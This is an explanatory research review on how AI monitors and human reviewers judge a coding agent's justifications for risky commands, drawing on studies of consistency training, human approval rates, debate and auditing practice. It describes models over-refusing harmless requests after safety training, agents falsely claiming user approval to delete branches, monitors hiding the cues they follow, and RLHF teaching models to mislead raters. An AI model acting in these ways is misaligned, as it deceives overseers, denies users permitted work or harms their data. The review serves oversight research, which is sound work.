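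Each version raised the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 68% to about 80%, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions. The first version raised this share from 86% to 89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the first version made Gemini 2.5 Flash much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. On one test, it answered 73% of such requests, down from 98%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples to the training would reduce these refusals. They also warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

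What a monitor learns depends on what the developer counts as irrelevant. Training it to give the same verdict on a calm and an emphatic version of one justification would teach it to ignore tone. But if it were trained to give the same verdict with and without the justification, it would learn to ignore the content too, including a true reminder that the user said "yes". The suggested answer in the sycophancy tests was always wrong, so the results can't show whether the trained models would still accept a right one.

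The method also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven forms of consistency training on models deliberately given bad habits. The two versions that Irpan and colleagues used cut cheating on tasks by about 50 percentage points. But in models that already agreed with users' mistakes, they increased this sycophancy by 10 and 19 points on average. The models' answers to plain questions already contained the fault, so the training spread it. Across all the methods, only a quarter of runs reduced sycophancy. The increase came mainly from models without ordinary instruction training, so a commercial monitor may be at less risk. Still, if a monitor is too lenient before it reads any justification, consistency training could make that leniency more stable.

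In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found another side effect in an experiment closer to a monitor's situation. They used a short argument for a wrong answer as the training cue. After standard consistency training, two small open models followed this argument less often. But when the models did follow an added cue, they mentioned it less often in their responses. A monitor trained this way might follow a justification and leave it out of its stated reasons.

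Their alternative rewards the model only for how often it chooses the suggested answer. The model answers each question 128 times with the argument and 128 times without it. Let p be the share of responses that choose the suggested answer when the argument is present, and p₀ the share that choose it anyway. For each response with the argument, T is 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

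$$r=-(p-p_0)(T-p)$$

If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, a response that follows the argument gets a reward of −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Once p and p₀ are equal, the reward is zero. The rest of the response doesn't affect the reward, so the model isn't penalized for mentioning the argument.

For kinds of cue that were not in the training data, this method reduced the cues' influence as much as standard training did in one model and more in the other. It also largely preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, although one model mentioned the training argument itself less often. The method doesn't need a version of the input without the cue, so a developer could also apply it to function names. But as in the earlier work, every cue pointed to a wrong answer, so the experiment did not test for stubbornness.

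### Would the training carry over to an agent's actions?

Some evidence suggests that these skills transfer between sets of questions. Models given persuasion-balanced training on trivia adopted less misinformation on other factual questions. The training also helped when a strong model and a weaker one discussed commonsense reasoning questions. Before training, their joint accuracy was 5.3 points lower if the strong model spoke first, but afterwards the order made a difference of only 0.8 points.

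It is much less certain that this training would transfer to judging an agent's actions. A model that has learned to prefer the more plausible answer can draw on its general knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't include whether a particular user approved a particular deletion. The claim "the user approved this" is plausible in most sessions, because most of what agents do is authorised. A monitor that judged by plausibility would therefore accept the claim even when it was false. Tan and colleagues' results are another reason not to assume transfer. After the same balanced training, the model dropped 14% of its right answers on safety questions and 74% on knowledge questions.

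A suitable test would use pairs of recorded sessions with the same request, command and justification. In one session of each pair, an earlier message from the user approves deleting the branches that the command would delete, and in the other it approves deleting different ones. The justification is then true in one session and false in the other, so the monitor can get both right only by checking the record. Researchers would compare an untrained monitor with one trained only on factual questions and one trained on other agent sessions. They should also run each monitor without the justification to see whether reading it helps.

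Suppose the untrained monitor allows 80% of deletions when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, a gap of 30 points. If training changes these figures to 50% and 20%, the monitor has only become stricter. If it changes them to 80% and 40%, the monitor has become better at telling true claims from false ones. Researchers would need roughly 640 pairs of sessions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that 10-point improvement, or fewer if both monitors judge the same pairs. They could make these pairs fairly easily, since changing one message in a session makes its partner.

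## Are people better than models at judging an agent's justification?

Some decisions go to a person even when the monitor is well trained. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, both return some decisions to the user after a block. The user may then read a justification that the monitor never saw, because Claude Code's auto mode hides the agent's messages from the monitor but not from the user. If people are easier to persuade than models, hiding justifications from the monitor leaves the hardest cases to the user, who is more likely than the monitor to believe a misleading one.

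### What people look at before they approve

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About two-thirds of all respondents check the agent's reasoning or logs, but many sometimes cut this short or skip it because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read nothing and shipped the result because it passed a test. These are self-reports, so actual habits are probably worse.

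Approval requests often give the user little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and a few ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that such a line may not reveal what the command will do. The user then has the same difficulty as a monitor that sees only commands. An explanation from the agent would help, but it might also mislead the user.

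### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest comparison of people with a monitor. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands. The following table is based on the published counts.

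| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. A tester who checked everything auto mode allowed would have added only six catches, raising the total to 89.6%. The testers also approved 85% of the commands auto mode blocked. That rate doesn't predict how often users would override a block, because a person who knows that a monitor blocked a command would probably check it more carefully.

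The study measures people's attention and provides little evidence about whether justifications persuade them. Anthropic reports that only the prompt's text changed. It doesn't mention any justification for the dangerous command, and it didn't compare prompts with and without one. The testers' results over time also suggest inattention. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. That 5% is only slightly above the roughly 3% of all permission requests that Claude Code users reject.

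The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer working on a live system might have been more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so the study compares only how often harmful commands were allowed.

People did better in a shorter experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Participants who approved each action individually let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw, even though supervising the agent was their whole task and 18 actions are probably too few to tire anyone. In a version with automated review by a model, people approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that reached them.

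### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

To measure persuasion, researchers have to vary the explanation while keeping the answer the same. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this with questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from a model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

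| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but more for right answers. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted wrong answers least often, seven points less than the group that saw no explanation.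 Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning text helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found the text unhelpful. The explanation they most often rated as helpful was the one-sided argument, which a different model had written after the answer was fixed. A reviewer's feeling that they understand an agent's explanation is therefore a poor reason to approve the action.

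Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it on 62.5% of the questions it got right and answered correctly on 27.5% of those it got wrong. Adding a model's explanation raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, and raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. The percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read the explanations did better than they would have by always accepting its answer.

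One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare the explanation with the text. Palod and colleagues chose people who usually could not make that comparison. When an agent claims that "the user approved this deletion", the user has an advantage over any monitor because they may remember whether they approved it. A security team member who reviews the case later would need to check the record.

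Findings elsewhere are also mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether explanations increase reliance on wrong advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on a model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But sources only help people who open them, and few do. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. They also tended to assume that a missing step was too obvious to state. An agent's account of deleting the old branches could similarly leave out whether it had permission, and a reader who thinks the deletion sensible might not notice.

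### Trust without feedback

A person who works with the same agent every day also forms a view of how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge this reliability in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. The model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

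When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People's trust was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

Someone who approves an agent's actions often doesn't find out whether the approval was right. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch, the colleague may not look for it for weeks, and until then the approval seems correct. Developers could occasionally insert a harmless test case and tell reviewers afterwards whether they judged it correctly. This would give reviewers feedback and show developers which reviewers had stopped reading.

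Jones and colleagues found little evidence that true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. Models that defended a right answer had an advantage only when the participant was already very confident. Conversations were much more persuasive than a one-line hint that stated the answer, and flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. A user who asks a blocked agent to explain itself may therefore be easier to persuade than one who reads a short request. However, the models in the study were instructed to persuade, and most coding agents are not.

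### Arguments for both answers, and time to investigate

An organisation might respond by giving human reviewers more material and more time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both in two experiments. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct, which is roughly what a reviewer can expect of an agent. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and the model's original answer was right on three-quarters of them.

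In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with an older OpenAI model and could then change their answers. Before the discussion, half read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Final accuracy was 73% in that group and 69% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the model, which scored 75% on its own.

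Reading the arguments for both sides did make people more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, and they moved less towards the model's answer in general. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and it rests on one question per person, so it needs repeating. But a safety reviewer most needs to catch the cases where the agent is wrong, so an intervention that helps only in those cases may be worthwhile even if average accuracy barely changes.

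Participants overcame the model's wrong answer in 72 conversations. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. In another 20, the model changed its answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that is competently deceptive or consistently mistaken.

The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a checklist written by GPT-4. The checklist did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. A person who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

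Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. In the branch example, a reviewer might feel reassured about the deletion after confirming that the branches are old and that their names match the agent's list, although neither fact is evidence that the user approved it.

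Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first lowers good researchers' scores, but the result fits the forensic practice of examining the evidence before the suspect's print. It also suggests that the choice of reviewer may matter more than what the reviewer is shown.

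### Debate with people and models as judges

A human reviewer can also hear an opponent argue against the agent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reports five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

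Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people could instead question a single model arguing for one answer, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, while their confidence rose. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could also be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence that debate helps, although that group started lower and had more room to improve.

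Combining separate judgements worked even better. When the researchers pooled participants' answers by vote, giving more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. For serious cases, an organisation might therefore do better to collect several reviewers' verdicts independently than to hold a meeting.

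The researchers ran the same debates with models as judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma 3 4B's loss were statistically significant. A single advocate also significantly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. People therefore benefited more from debate than most of the models did, but five of the six models still finished more than 20 points above the people.

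The models probably did better largely because they already knew many of the facts. When the researchers instructed the five larger models to hold a true or a false general belief, as the human participants did, the models started close to 50% and finished between 51% and 61%, about where the people finished. This suggests that debate corrects people and models about equally well.

When judging an agent's actions, a model can read a long script in seconds and may recognise a dangerous command that a tired person overlooks, but the user knows what they meant by "old branches" and whether a colleague still needs one. It therefore seems sensible to ask people about intent and permission and leave reading commands mostly to the monitor. No published experiment appears to have given people and models the same agent actions, with and without the same justifications, so this division of labour remains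 untested.

### Training on people's approval

Human judgements can also affect what agents write. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters approve of answers that merely sound right, the model can learn to produce more of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more convincing without making it better at its tasks. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the texts and 18.3% for the programs.

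A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributes much of this result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, the reviewers found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

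Other evidence for that incentive is stronger. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

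Approvals of an agent's actions would be an especially poor training signal. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request, so an agent rewarded for each approval would be rewarded almost as much for careless work as for careful work. The few rejections would teach it to avoid whatever leads users to reject a request, which might be real danger or only an alarming phrase. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and advise against treating them as evidence of what users want.

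### How auditors treat management's word

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, because a company's managers know the most about its accounts and usually want them to look good. AS 1105, the American standard on audit evidence, lists questioning company staff as a way to gather evidence, but states that this alone is not enough to support an auditor's conclusion about an important claim in the accounts.

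The standard ranks evidence partly by its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get through somebody else. Internal records deserve more weight if the company has effective controls over them. The same ranking applies fairly naturally to the branch example.

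| Type of evidence | In an audit | In the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | A manager says that a customer has paid | The agent writes that the user approved the deletion |
| Internal record with weak controls | A ledger that the manager can change | A log that the agent can edit |
| Internal record with strong controls | A ledger that the manager cannot change | An approval log that the agent cannot edit |
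| Direct evidence from an independent source | The bank's reply to the auditor | The user's own message, passed to the monitor by software |

Auditors also have managers sign a letter confirming the managers' main statements. The letter adds to the other evidence but does not replace it. A monitor could use a justification in the same way, as a list of statements to test and a record of what the agent claimed at the time.

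The 2020 collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can happen when auditors do not get evidence directly. Wirecard's accounts included €1.9 billion in bank balances that probably never existed. According to the Financial Times, its auditor, EY, relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, and did not ask a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there. The documents looked like independent evidence, as a test result does when the agent wrote the test itself.

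The analogy is weaker where auditing depends on penalties. In the United States, company officers who mislead their auditors break the law, and a manager who signs a false letter to them risks prosecution. An agent has no career or liberty to lose, so its signature would not make its statement more credible. A developer can retrain or replace an agent that lies, but only after somebody discovers the lie.

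Auditors also have weeks to examine events that have already happened. They can test a sample of transactions and tolerate small errors, because their task is to decide whether the accounts as a whole are materially wrong. A live monitor has seconds to decide whether a command may run, and allowing a thousand harmless deletions does not make up for allowing a harmful one. It rarely has time to write to an outside source for confirmation.

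Even with more time, a monitor may have no independent source to check. Auditors can use records that banks and customers keep themselves, but an agent may have written most of the files in its workspace. The user is the best outside source on permission, but asking about every action would bring back the stream of requests that users approve without reading. A monitor that follows the auditors' rule therefore has to ask only about actions where the record doesn't show whether the user gave permission and the damage would be hard to undo. It should also write the question in its own words, because a user who reads the agent's version is reading the agent's justification.
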